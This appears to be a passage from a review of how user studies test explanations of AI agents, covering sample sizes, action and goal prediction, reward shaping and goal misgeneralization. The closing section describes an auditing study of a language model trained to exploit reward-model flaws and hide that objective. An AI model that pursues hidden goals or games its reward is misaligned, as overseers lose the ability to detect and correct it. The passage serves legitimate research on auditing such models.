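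Showing equivalence takes a large sample. If the explanation has no effect, the experiment needs about 239 people per condition for an 80% chance of showing that any effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction. That is more than four times as many as it needs to detect a 10-point gain. A researcher who only wants to rule out a gain of 5 points or more, not a loss, can use one of the two tests and about 173 people per condition.

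A Bayesian analysis can use the same margin, called the region of practical equivalence, to give a probability for each range of effects. With no strong prior expectation, the example gives a 77% probability that the effect lies within 5 points of zero, 21% for a larger gain, and 3% for a larger loss. These probabilities describe the uncertainty better than "not significant", but they depend on the margin, so researchers should set it before they see the data.

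The margin also guards against the opposite error of treating a trivial gain as important. With thousands of participants, a gain of 1 point can be statistically significant but too small to justify the time users spend reading the explanations.

### What to report

Several reviews have counted what user studies leave out. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) covered 121 studies, with samples from 3 to 680 people and an average of 95. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) excluded 19 papers because their descriptions lacked necessary details, and another 18 because the participants had no relevant knowledge. The table combines counts from three reviews. Their searches ended between 2022 and early 2024, so practice may have improved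 since.

| What to report | How often studies left it out | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the sample size | 194 of 220 | Peters and Carman |
| Technical background of lay participants | 107 of 152 | Peters and Carman |
| Participants' knowledge of AI | 87 of 121 | Zhang, An and colleagues |
| Participants' knowledge of the subject | 64 of 121 | Zhang, An and colleagues |
| Gender | 65 of 121 | Zhang, An and colleagues |
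| Age | 61 of 121 | Zhang, An and colleagues |
| Any information about pay | 8 of 97 | Kaur and colleagues |
| What participants knew about their pay | 92 of 97 | Kaur and colleagues |

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) adds that most studies which do report expertise rely on participants' own ratings, and recommends more objective indicators. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks for the smallest effect a study could detect and for any dependence between observations. A full report of an experiment on explanations would also include:

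- the recruitment platform and dates, the training, and the wording of every check
- the number of people excluded from each condition and why, including suspected AI use
- the number of people, test cases and answers per person
- the preregistered plan, any departures from it, and every comparison made
- the difference between conditions in percentage points, with its interval and the smallest difference that would matter
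- the population to which the conclusions apply

Peters and Carman found that 150 of the 220 studies made at least one claim about people or users in general. Their standard is strict, since a single sentence in the present tense could be enough. But their remedy is easy to follow, as researchers need only write that participants "preferred" an explanation rather than that people "prefer" it.

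## Why reinforcement learning agents are harder to test

An image classifier gives each picture one label, so a researcher can show people pictures, ask them to predict the labels, and count the correct predictions. A reinforcement learning agent acts many times, and each action changes the situation it faces next, so the researcher has to decide which moments to show, how far ahead people should predict, and what counts as a correct answer. Two early experiments show how much these decisions matter.

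### A war game built for an experiment

Anderson and colleagues wanted all 124 of their participants to judge the same decisions by the same agent. Commercial strategy games offer too many choices for this (by one estimate, about 10²⁶ possible actions in StarCraft II), and earlier studies had found that different viewers of such games notice different decisions. The researchers therefore built a war game in which the agent only chose which of four map quadrants to attack.

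All participants saw the map, the agent's moves and the score. One group saw nothing else, while the other three also saw heat maps, reward bars or both. Each two-hour session began with a 20-minute tutorial and three practice decisions. Participants gave a reason for each of their 14 predictions. They saw any explanation of the agent's decision only after predicting it, so the explanation couldn't reveal the answer, but it could help them predict later decisions.

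The researchers graded participants' final descriptions of the agent with a rubric. Four basic ideas, such as that the agent tried to maximize its score, were worth 25% each. Finer points added a little to the grade, and mistakes took a little off. Two researchers independently identified the ideas in a fifth of the descriptions and agreed more than 80% of the time, so one of them did the rest.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that only participants who saw both heat maps and reward bars scored higher than those who saw no explanation (p = .005). But their results don't establish that the heat maps added anything to the reward bars. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without heat maps, scored significantly higher than those who didn't (p = .012). The same comparison for heat maps was not significant (p = .086).

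The researchers also randomly assigned explanations to whole sessions rather than to individuals. If one session had a clearer tutorial than another, everyone in it would have benefited, so an analysis that treats the 124 people as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

The accuracy of people's predictions depended more on the decision than on the explanation. At four of the 14 decision points, at least 75% of people without explanations predicted correctly. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group beat the 25% expected from guessing. An average over all 14 decisions would not have shown these differences, and the researchers could interpret them only because they had asked participants for their reasons. No group improved over the session. People with both explanations ran out of time 17 times,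 compared with 10 times in the other three groups together.

### Predicting the next action in StarCraft II

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations of agents with a design that has since become standard. Participants study explanations of some clips, then predict what the agent will do next in new clips shown without explanations.

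Their agent played a simplified StarCraft II with four actions, such as building barracks or attacking. The researchers generated explanations from a graph of causes and effects in the game. They drew the graph's arrows by hand and used the agent's recorded experience to estimate how strongly each action affected quantities such as the number of buildings or soldiers. If a participant asked why the agent had not built barracks, the answer was that it preferred to build supply depots so that it could destroy more enemy units and buildings later.

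The 120 participants, recruited online, formed four groups of 30. After each of five 15-second clips, those who received explanations could ask why the agent had or hadn't taken an action. Everyone then made eight predictions. Four involved behaviour like that in the clips, and the other four required people to combine what they had learned from several clips. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong prediction earned 0.

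| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| List of relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal explanation | 10.20 |
| Short causal explanation | 10.90 |

Participants given short causal explanations scored significantly higher than those given no explanation (p = .006) or lists of variables (p = .034). Those given detailed causal explanations did not score significantly higher than either group. The low scores are hard to interpret because someone who always answered "I don't know" would have scored 8. With no credit for "I don't know", the group without explanations was right 53% of the time and the group with short causal explanations 68%, a difference of about 1.2 correct predictions out of eight.

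Participants' ratings of how well the explanations helped them understand did not differ significantly between these two groups, although their scores did.

### When several actions are equally good

Suppose an agent has to reach a square above it and to the right. Going up and then right takes as long as going right and then up, so a participant who knows where the agent is heading can still predict the wrong first step.

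Learned values are rarely exactly equal, but the differences can be too small to mean much. *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which an agent's average Q-value is 9.84 for going up and 9.66 for going down. Retraining or a slight change in the scene could reverse a ranking this close. Some agents also choose actions at random. If an agent goes up 55% of the time in some state, nobody can expect to predict its choice there correctly more than 55% of the time.

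One remedy is to test people on decisions where the agent's Q-values differ widely, or to accept any action whose value is close to the best. The values should be the agent's own, because otherwise people could score well by knowing good moves without knowing the agent. Alabdulkarim and colleagues have some evidence that important decisions are easier to predict. They trained separate models of how each source of reward influenced their agent. Together, the models matched the agent's action 72% of the time overall, 83% where at least one influence was fairly strong, and over 90% where influences were stronger still. But a test limited to such decisions can't show whether people understand the agent's behaviour the rest of the time.

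### Predicting a step and predicting a plan

An agent's next action can be easy to guess without an explanation, which leaves explanations little room to improve people's predictions. Alabdulkarim and colleagues had 81 people predict whether an agent would go up or down to reach a green square while avoiding dangerous objects. On the two scored predictions, people who saw the agent's past routes but no explanations were right 75% and 70% of the time. People who also read an explanation of which route passed closer to danger were right 90% and 95% of the time.

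Someone can also predict an agent's single steps well without foreseeing where they lead. A person who predicts each step with 90% accuracy, and whose mistakes are independent, gets a whole 20-step sequence right only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Most experiments don't reveal this problem because they show participants the true situation before each prediction, so mistakes can't accumulate. Conversely, a person may know that a robot will cross a bridge but be wrong about which way it will step around a rock.

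Gyevnar and Towers suggest asking users about an agent's sub-goals, such as crossing the nearest bridge. They acknowledge that there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goals, so researchers may have to label them by hand. It is easier to ask about an observable event, such as whether the agent will cross the bridge within the next 20 steps, and then run the agent to check.

People seem to think about agents in these longer terms anyway. In *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up to the StarCraft II study, 30 people wrote 240 explanations of an agent's behaviour, and most referred to a future action. The researchers therefore added to their causal explanations the later action that the current one makes possible. For example, training marines makes it possible to attack. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement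 Learning* (2020) reports a test of these explanations on 90 people in three scenarios:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Causal with future action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescuing a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The explanations with a future action worked better than giving no explanation in every scenario. They were significantly better than ordinary causal explanations only when people were building with the agent, and there participants were asked what they themselves should do next. The large gain in that scenario shows that people could cooperate better with the agent, but it does not show that they could predict it better. The fighting scenario also allowed a retest of the original causal result. The gain of 15 points was similar to the one in the earlier study, but it narrowly missed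 significance when the researchers compared participants' scores instead of individual answers (p = .056).

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, point out that linking each cause to an action works poorly when an agent controls many units. An arrow from "attacking units" to "enemy base" shows only what anyone watching can see. Their graphs instead link the numbers of each kind of unit, so a viewer can see, for example, that more ranged soldiers tend to reduce the enemy's heavy ones. The researchers asked eight experienced strategy gamers to predict what would happen a few steps later. All eight answers were right with the new graphs, compared with four of eight with SHAP values. The result is only suggestive, as the researchers say. The two conditions also differed in that only people with SHAP values could look back at earlier moments in the game.

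Some behaviour isn't visible in any single action or plan. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on explaining recurring behaviour, gives the example of a music service that answers 10% of all requests with the same song. Each choice may be reasonable, and only the repetition needs explaining. The paper proposes defining a behaviour as a number calculated from the policy, such as the probability of choosing that song averaged over many requests. It doesn't test this on people, but an experimenter could ask participants to estimate such a number with and without an explanation.

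Researchers still use action prediction despite these problems. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people saw situations from Ms. Pacman next to a decision tree and worked out which action the tree would choose. A high score shows that people can follow the tree's branches, but not that they could predict the tree's actions without seeing it.

### Choosing which moments to show

An agent's policy determines which situations it encounters. If a driving agent always slows down early near cyclists, recordings of it will contain no close calls, so viewers can't learn how it would react to one. Even when a recording includes every kind of situation, the mix of test cases can determine the experiment's result.

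Suppose 90% of an agent's decisions are routine and people predict 95% of them correctly. An explanation raises their accuracy on the difficult 10% from 40% to 70%. On a random sample of decisions, overall accuracy rises by 3 points, from 89.5% to 92.5%. On a test with equal numbers of routine and difficult decisions, it rises by 15 points, from 67.5% to 82.5%. Because the choice of test cases changes the result this much, researchers should say how they chose them and report accuracy on routine and difficult decisions separately.

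An experimenter can also make sure that participants have something to learn. In the first episode of their experiment, Alabdulkarim and colleagues waited for each participant to predict a route and then chose which object was dangerous, so that the prediction was always wrong. The later scores measure how well people recovered from that mistake, which may differ from how well they would have understood the agent if nobody had misled them.

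Several tools make the selection less arbitrary. HIGHLIGHTS (2018) picks moments at which the agent's Q-values differ most between actions. But those values can be wrong, and if they don't reflect a danger, the summary may leave out the moments when the agent is likely to fail. ASQ-IT (2024) lets people search recorded play for situations they describe, such as a car that starts behind another in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. The search can find only situations the agent has already encountered.

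Researchers have to change the situation themselves to see anything else. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* did this to check claims that researchers had made from heat maps. Its survey found 46 such claims in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence. One popular claim was about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. Heat maps often light up around a gap in the wall, and many people had concluded that agents learn to aim the ball through gaps. If they do, the bright area should move with the gap. The researchers shifted the bricks sideways and also mirrored the scene, but the bright area did not consistently follow the gap.

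The researchers also studied Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was almost always bright on the maps. When they replaced the score with random, fixed or falling numbers, the agent earned less reward, often because it died early, so it evidently depended on the score in some way. But the maps hardly changed, so they didn't show how the agent used the score. A third impression, that enemies look brighter when they are close to the player, wasn't supported when the researchers measured distance and brightness.

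These experiments show that a heat map is weak evidence for a claim about what an agent has learned, but they don't prove that each claim is false. In Breakout, the researchers measured where the map was bright, not where the agent aimed the ball. A changed scene may also be unlike anything the agent saw in training, in which case the agent's behaviour there may reveal little about ordinary play.

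### Different rewards, same behaviour

A participant who watches an agent may try to work out what it is rewarded for. Even unlimited observation can't always settle this, because different reward functions can produce exactly the same behaviour. The best-known way to construct an example is potential-based shaping, which turns a reward function R into another one, R′:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

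Here the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, and γ is the discount factor. The potential Φ gives every state a number, which must be 0 in states where the episode ends but can be anything elsewhere. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this change never alters which policies are optimal. They also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, no other change is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

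Suppose an agent moves left or right, one square at a time, along a row of four squares: A, B, C and an exit. Under R, it earns 10 points for reaching the exit and nothing for any other move. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 0 for A, 10 for B, 20 for C and 0 for the exit.

| Move | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| B to C | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8 |
| C to exit | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 20 = −10 |
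| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 |
| C to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 20 = −11 |

Under R′, the agent loses 10 points when it reaches the exit, yet the best policy is still to go straight there. From C, leaving immediately gives a discounted total of −10 points. Stepping back to B, returning to C and then leaving gives −11.9 (−11 + 0.9 × 8 − 0.81 × 10), and moving between B and C forever gives −20.

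This works because the added terms cancel along any route, leaving only −Φ(s) for the starting state. The value of every action in that state therefore changes by the same amount, giving Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s), and the ranking of actions stays the same. A person who learned only that the agent loses 10 points at the exit under R′ would be right about the reward, but would probably expect the agent to avoid the exit.

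In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward function. They note that behaviour from several tasks can reduce the ambiguity. Suppose one participant thinks the agent wants to reach the exit and another thinks it wants to move right. In the row of squares, both predict every move correctly. If the exit were at the left end instead, they would predict different moves.

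Blocking squares or changing where the agent starts would not distinguish R from R′, because they have the same best policies in those cases too. The difference doesn't matter to anyone who only needs to predict a well-trained agent. Experimenters should therefore score beliefs about goals that lead to different behaviour, and show the agent in situations where its behaviour would differ. This is also necessary for a fair test in which people pick a goal from a list, like the one by Towers and colleagues.

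### When agents make mistakes

The argument about shaping assumes that agents choose the best action, but real agents often don't. The war-game agent predicted exaggerated penalties for hitting its own side, which Anderson and colleagues traced to its training. To explore the game, the agent chose targets at random 90% of the time at first and 10% by the end, so it sometimes hit its own side. Its learning algorithm, SARSA, estimates how much reward the agent will get if it keeps exploring like this. The agent stopped choosing targets at random after training, but its estimates remained pessimistic.

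These errors can still affect what the agent does. The participant with the highest rubric score wrote that the agent attacked the largest bases because they would damage it the most, and that damage would stop it from harming its allies later. Someone who assumed that the agent's estimates were sensible would not consider this explanation.

Mistakes also make goals harder to infer, since an agent that misses a target may be clumsy or may not be pursuing it. Skalse and colleagues consider a standard model of an imperfect agent, in which the probability of each action is

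π(a | s) = exp(βA(s, a)) / Σ exp(βA(s, a′))

The sum is over the actions a′ available in state s. A(s, a) is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones, and β sets how reliably the agent chooses better actions. Suppose there are two actions and the worse one has an A of −1. If β is 1, the agent chooses the better action 73% of the time. It would do the same if the worse action had an A of −0.5 and β were 2. An observer who sees only these choices can't tell a large difference in A with a low β from a smaller difference with a higher β.

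In a small game, researchers can calculate the best move at each point and check whether the agent made it. They can then include equal numbers of good and bad moves in the test, as in Hase and Bansal's balanced design. In a complicated game, nobody may know the best move, but researchers can still include episodes in which the agent clearly failed. They also need these episodes to test whether people can predict failures.

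### One trained agent is a sample of one

Training depends partly on a random seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The seed determines the initial settings of the agent's neural network and which actions the agent tries. Training again with a new seed produces a different agent, which may behave differently and have other weaknesses. An explanation that helps people understand one agent may therefore not help them understand another.

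Anderson and colleagues tested people on one agent, and Madumal and colleagues took their clips from a recording of a single 22-minute game. Researchers can't find out whether such results apply to other agents by recruiting more people. If the benefit of an explanation varies between agents with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and a study of one agent finds a gain of 10 points, the average gain across agents could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to 26 points, however many people took part. Testing four agents would reduce the margin of error from about 16 points either way to 8, and testing 16 agents would reduce it to 4.

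Researchers could train several agents and randomly assign each participant to one of them. A study of 120 people could assign 30 to each of four agents without recruiting anyone extra, although it would need more training runs and more clips. The statistical model should then let both accuracy and the benefit of the explanation vary between agents, just as it does for test cases. Researchers need more than one agent to support a claim about an explanation method in general, but one is enough if the question concerns a particular agent that people will use.

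### Learning the game first

People need to understand a game before they can predict an agent's moves in it, whereas most can judge whether a film review is favourable without training. The tutorial in the war-game study took 20 minutes, even though 97 of the 124 participants already had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games. Zhang and colleagues recruited only experts and still gave them a quiz on the rules, which all eight passed at the first attempt. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people read a simple introduction to reinforcement learning before watching six videos of agents learning, and the study took a median of 57 minutes. Long preparation leaves less time for the test and may exclude the people who most need an explanation.

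A purpose-built game is quicker to learn, but Anderson and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in more complex games. Researchers can also train participants until they pass a test of the rules, then assign them to groups. This ensures that everyone starts with a minimum knowledge of the game, but an explanation of the agent can still teach them more about it.

It is particularly hard to tell whether the causal explanations in StarCraft II taught people about the agent or about the game, because the graph they came from describes how actions affect the game. A participant who learned from an explanation that an army needs barracks could predict any sensible player better, including this agent. In the follow-up study, explanations helped most in the cooperative scenario, where people had to choose their own actions, which also suggests that they taught people about the game. A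 control group could see the same facts about the game without any reference to the agent's choices. If the people who read about the agent still predicted it better, knowledge of the game could not account for the difference.

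## Testing whether people know an agent's objective

An agent's objective is the goal it actually pursues. Someone who knows it can roughly predict what the agent will do in situations they have never seen. The most direct test of this knowledge is goal identification, in which people pick the agent's goal from a list.

### How goal identification works

The test has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses an environment that allows several different goals, and writes a reward function for each.
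2. The researcher trains a separate agent on each reward function.
3. The researcher collects situations from the environment and generates explanations of what each agent does in them.
4. Participants see a situation with an explanation of one agent's behaviour, and choose that agent's goal from the list.
5. An answer is correct if it matches the reward function the agent was trained on.

If people choose from a list of four goals, guessing is right 25% of the time. The goals have to lead to different behaviour, and the explanation can't name the agent's goal, since that would give away the answer.

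Goal identification is one of four tests that Gyevnar and Towers propose for people who debug agents. They illustrate the tests with a small grid world in which an agent controls a soldier and skeletons threaten a villager. A participant might predict the soldier's next action (it will step north), identify its goal (protecting the villager, not just hunting skeletons) or identify its sub-goal (reaching the nearest bridge). The fourth test is about the soldier's counterfactual policy, such as whether it would attack the nearest skeleton if the villager stood three squares closer.

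| Test | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Easy to check in almost any environment | Can be easy to guess, and says little about long episodes |
| Goal | Easy to score, and still works if the environment varies | Needs several reward functions and a trained agent for each |
| Sub-goal | Informative about long episodes | Has no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
| Counterfactual policy | Easy to check by running the agent on the changed situation | Finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computing |

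The tests also differ in which explanations they can fairly assess. A sentence that describes the agent's next action gives away the answer to a next-action test but is acceptable in a goal test. Counterfactual explanations usually give away the answer to a counterfactual test. A sub-goal test is the least restrictive of the four because it can include explanations that mention the next action or the final goal.

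### Four goals in Ms. Pacman

In Ms. Pacman, the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. Eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a short time, and the player can then eat them too. Towers and colleagues trained one agent for each of four goals:

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
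| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

They included the last goal to find out whether people could recognize an aim that no sensible player would have.

The experiment compared four kinds of explanation. Similar training clips were videos from the agent's training that showed it playing on from a comparable situation. Reward forecasts used text and a chart to show the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 time steps. Next-action descriptions gave the agent's next action in words. The fourth kind was heat maps.

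The researchers collected 20 game situations, five for each goal, and paired every situation with every agent, which produced 80 questions for each kind of explanation. Each of the 100 participants answered four questions about each kind, and five people answered each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Answers given as "confident" or "very confident" | Correct when "very confident" |
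|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar training clips | 53.0% | 44 | 68% | 60.3% |
| Reward forecasts | 34.9% | 9 | 45% | 35.5% |
| Next-action descriptions | 28.7% | 8 | 55% | 20.8% |
| Heat maps | 22.5% | 5 | 47% | 24.4% |

If everyone had guessed, about 5 people in 100 would have got at least three of the four questions right. Only people who saw the clips did much better than that, and they still often confused goals that call for similar play. When the agent's goal was to eat dots, 46 of their answers named pills and ghosts and 41 named dots. Among people who saw heat maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four agents.

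People shown the reward forecasts did better than guessing would plausibly produce, but mostly because of one goal. They recognized the agent that was trying to lose a life 50.5% of the time, and the other three agents only about 30% of the time. Towers and colleagues point out that losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so anyone who noticed a minus sign could identify it without understanding the agent's play. A person who used this shortcut and otherwise guessed would average 50% over the four goals, so most participants didn't make full use of it. Adding another goal with negative rewards, such as a penalty for each dot eaten, would remove the shortcut.

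With next-action descriptions, people did best on the agent that was trying to survive (46.5%), but they also chose "survive" too often. Each goal was correct for 100 of the 400 questions, yet participants chose survival 144 times, dots 111 times, losing a life 86 times, and pills and ghosts 59 times. They chose survival for about a third of the agents that had a different goal. The descriptions therefore helped them recognize the survival agent a little, but much of the 46.5% came from their tendency to choose survival whatever the agent's goal.

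Towers and colleagues suspect that people would rather believe an agent is trying to survive or eat dots than that it is trying to die. This can't be the whole explanation, because hunting ghosts is a normal way to play and people chose it least often. A single step towards a dot or away from a ghost may just look like eating or surviving.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, except with the clips. With next-action descriptions, accuracy was between 28% and 30% for "unconfident", "neutral" and "confident" answers, and 21% (10 out of 48) for "very confident" ones. Towers and colleagues say that accuracy with these descriptions fell as confidence rose, but it barely differed across the first three of those levels. With clips, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. Yet participants rated their understanding of the two kinds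 of explanation almost equally, at 3.50 out of 5 for next-action descriptions and 3.56 for clips.

The experiment had no group without explanations, but someone who saw only the situation could not have averaged more than 25%, however well they knew the game, because every situation appeared equally often with every agent. A more important omission is a group that watched ordinary recordings of the agent. A training clip shows the agent playing, and people might have done as well after watching any few seconds of its play. Without that comparison, it isn't clear whether choosing a clip from a similar situation helped.

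Some participants may also not have been trying. Towers and colleagues regret leaving out attention checks, and several participants said the task or the explanations confused them. People who took longer overall tended to be more accurate (r = 0.325). They describe this relationship as weak and making no significant difference, but with 100 people, this correlation has a p-value of about .001. Clearer instructions and attention checks might have raised all four scores.

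### Asking what an agent values most

Many agents' objectives give different weights to several things, so people can't describe them by choosing a single goal. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) asked people which objects mattered most to each of three Ms. Pacman agents. One agent was trained on the game's usual rewards, which are highest for blue ghosts. Another was rewarded only for energy pills, and the third got a point for every step it stayed alive.

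Participants saw five important moments from each agent's play and the action the agent took in each. They then chose up to two objects from a list of six. They scored a point if they chose the right object and no wrong one, and they still got the point if they also chose Pacman.

A control group saw only the moments and actions. Two other groups also saw a counterfactual version of each scene, made with Olson and colleagues' 2021 method for one group and a new method for the other.

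The control group averaged 0.80 points out of 3, the group with the older method 1.18, and the group with the new method 1.65. The new method was significantly better than both no explanation (p = .001) and the older method (p = .038). But people in the control group were significantly more satisfied than those who saw the older method's images.

Uneven exclusions make the result a little less certain. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, then excluded seven from the new method's group, two from the older method's group, and none from the control group. One reason for exclusion was never looking at a counterfactual image, which could not apply to the control group. But if all seven had been kept and had scored the control group's average, the new method's group would still have averaged 1.45, so the exclusions probably don't explain the benefit.

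The new method's altered images helped, even though only 46% to 59% of them, depending on the agent, made the agent take the intended action. Perhaps people learned which objects mattered by noticing which ones tended to change, so they didn't need every image to be accurate.

Participants then chose which of two agents should play on their behalf, once to score more points and once to survive longer. Neither kind of counterfactual image significantly improved these choices. Huber and colleagues note that choosing well also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts than an agent that lives longer, though people often assume that longer survival leads to a higher score. Someone who correctly identifies an agent's objective can therefore still misjudge how well it will perform.

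In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues had people compare the parts of an agent's reward in pairs. For example, participants said whether a driving agent prioritized speed, prioritized staying in the right-hand lane, or was indifferent. Participants never chose between agents, although Towers and colleagues describe the task as choosing the better of two agents.

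After exclusions, 127 people judged four driving agents and 159 judged three Ms. Pacman agents. Each person saw either important moments or randomly chosen ones, with or without reward bars. The bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments. Showing important moments instead of random ones significantly improved accuracy only in Ms. Pacman, and only without the bars.

Showing people both bars and important moments may help when an agent's priorities are close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time with bars and important moments, 44% with bars and random moments, and 26% or less without bars. The groups were small, and the intervals for the two groups with bars overlap.

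Reward bars almost show the answer, because the question is about the same types of reward that the bars display. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. The result is good evidence that people can read the bars, but weaker evidence that the bars would help someone predict the agent's behaviour.

Both earlier studies found explanations that significantly improved people's knowledge of what agents valued. Towers and colleagues are therefore too negative when they say that these two studies and their own all found poor performance despite high confidence.

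Septon and colleagues also found that they couldn't take the correct answers for Ms. Pacman directly from the rewards. An agent trained with equal weight on every type of reward concentrated on normal pills, the game's dots. Each was worth only 1 point, compared with 5 for an energy pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but the maze contains many of them. So the researchers watched each agent play several full games and checked its Q-values before deciding what it preferred.

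### When the training reward is the wrong answer

Towers and colleagues treat the goal each agent was trained on as its true goal. This works only if the agent learned to pursue that goal. In goal misgeneralization, an agent does well in training but competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, stress that this can happen even when the reward is exactly what the designers intended, because several goals can fit the same behaviour in training. Their definition concerns only what the agent does, so it doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

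Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts on the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, its only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained with other random seeds did the same.

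Suppose 100 people have to say whether this agent's goal is to collect the coin or to reach the right-hand end. Without an explanation, 30 choose the right-hand end, and with a good explanation, 80 do. If the researcher marks answers against the training reward, accuracy appears to fall from 70% to 20%, and the explanation looks harmful even though it helped people identify the agent's actual goal.

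To score people correctly, the researcher needs levels in which the possible goals lead to different behaviour:

| Level | If the agent seeks coins | If it seeks the end wall | If it keeps moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall, as in training | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |
| Coin somewhere else | Goes to the coin | Runs to the wall | Runs to the wall |
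| Coin somewhere else, and a wall the agent can pass through | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall | Goes through the wall |

Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with the passable wall. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, so "keeps moving right" describes its behaviour better than "seeks the end wall".

The same test showed that an explanation could be faithful to part of an agent and still mislead people about the agent's objective. The CoinRun agent has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, but the actor kept going. An explanation based on the critic would suggest that the agent was trying to reach the wall. This particular mismatch can't arise in the Ms. Pacman agents of Towers and colleagues, which choose actions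 directly from their Q-values.

A researcher can run the agent many times in levels like these and use the results as the answer key. One run isn't enough, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often this happens by counting how many coins an agent would collect if it couldn't see them. Participants can either choose the goal that best fits the agent's behaviour or predict what it will do in each level.

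The right answer can depend on training details that aren't part of the reward function. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. But more variety doesn't always solve the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), agents still misgeneralized after standard training on randomly generated grid worlds. Methods that select training levels by regret, the gap between an agent's score and the best possible one, were more robust but not completely reliable.

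Sometimes no objective on a multiple-choice list is quite right. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. Shields protected the agent but earned no reward. The training episodes lasted only 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone, but less single-mindedly than if it always preferred shields. If a participant had to choose between "always prefers shields" and "prefers shields only when there are monsters", either answer would be partly wrong.

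Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of partial preference. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them on a second object. Afterwards, they put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, running each pair 100 times.

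Brown and Young found that a single score for each object summarized an agent's preferences well. As in the standard model of an imperfect agent, the further apart two objects' scores are, the more reliably the agent chooses the one with the higher score. In 89.7% of cases, the model correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often from a pair that they had not used to calculate the scores. Agents also kept some of their earlier preferences after training on a second object, even for features the second object didn't have. A test that treated the most recent reward function as the correct answer would therefore miss some of these agents' preferences.

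Brown and Young's measurements could provide a better answer key for experiments on people, though they did not test people themselves. Participants could estimate how often an agent will choose a red ring over a black cross, for example, and the researcher could compare their estimates with the agent's choices in 100 runs. This would give partial credit to someone who knows that the agent tends to choose red but doesn't always do so.

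Towers and colleagues could check their answer key in a similar way. Their agents played the same game in training and in the experiment, so the training goals may be accurate. But because they paired every situation with every agent, three quarters of the questions put an agent in a situation collected for a different goal. An agent trained to eat dots might rarely face the situations that an agent trained to die gets into. They could run each agent from all 20 situations and record what it ate and how long it lived, to see whether its behaviour still fitted its training goal.

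### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers can also train a language model to pursue a secret objective and ask people to find it. This is harder than goal identification because people have to think of the objective themselves instead of recognizing it on a list. Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

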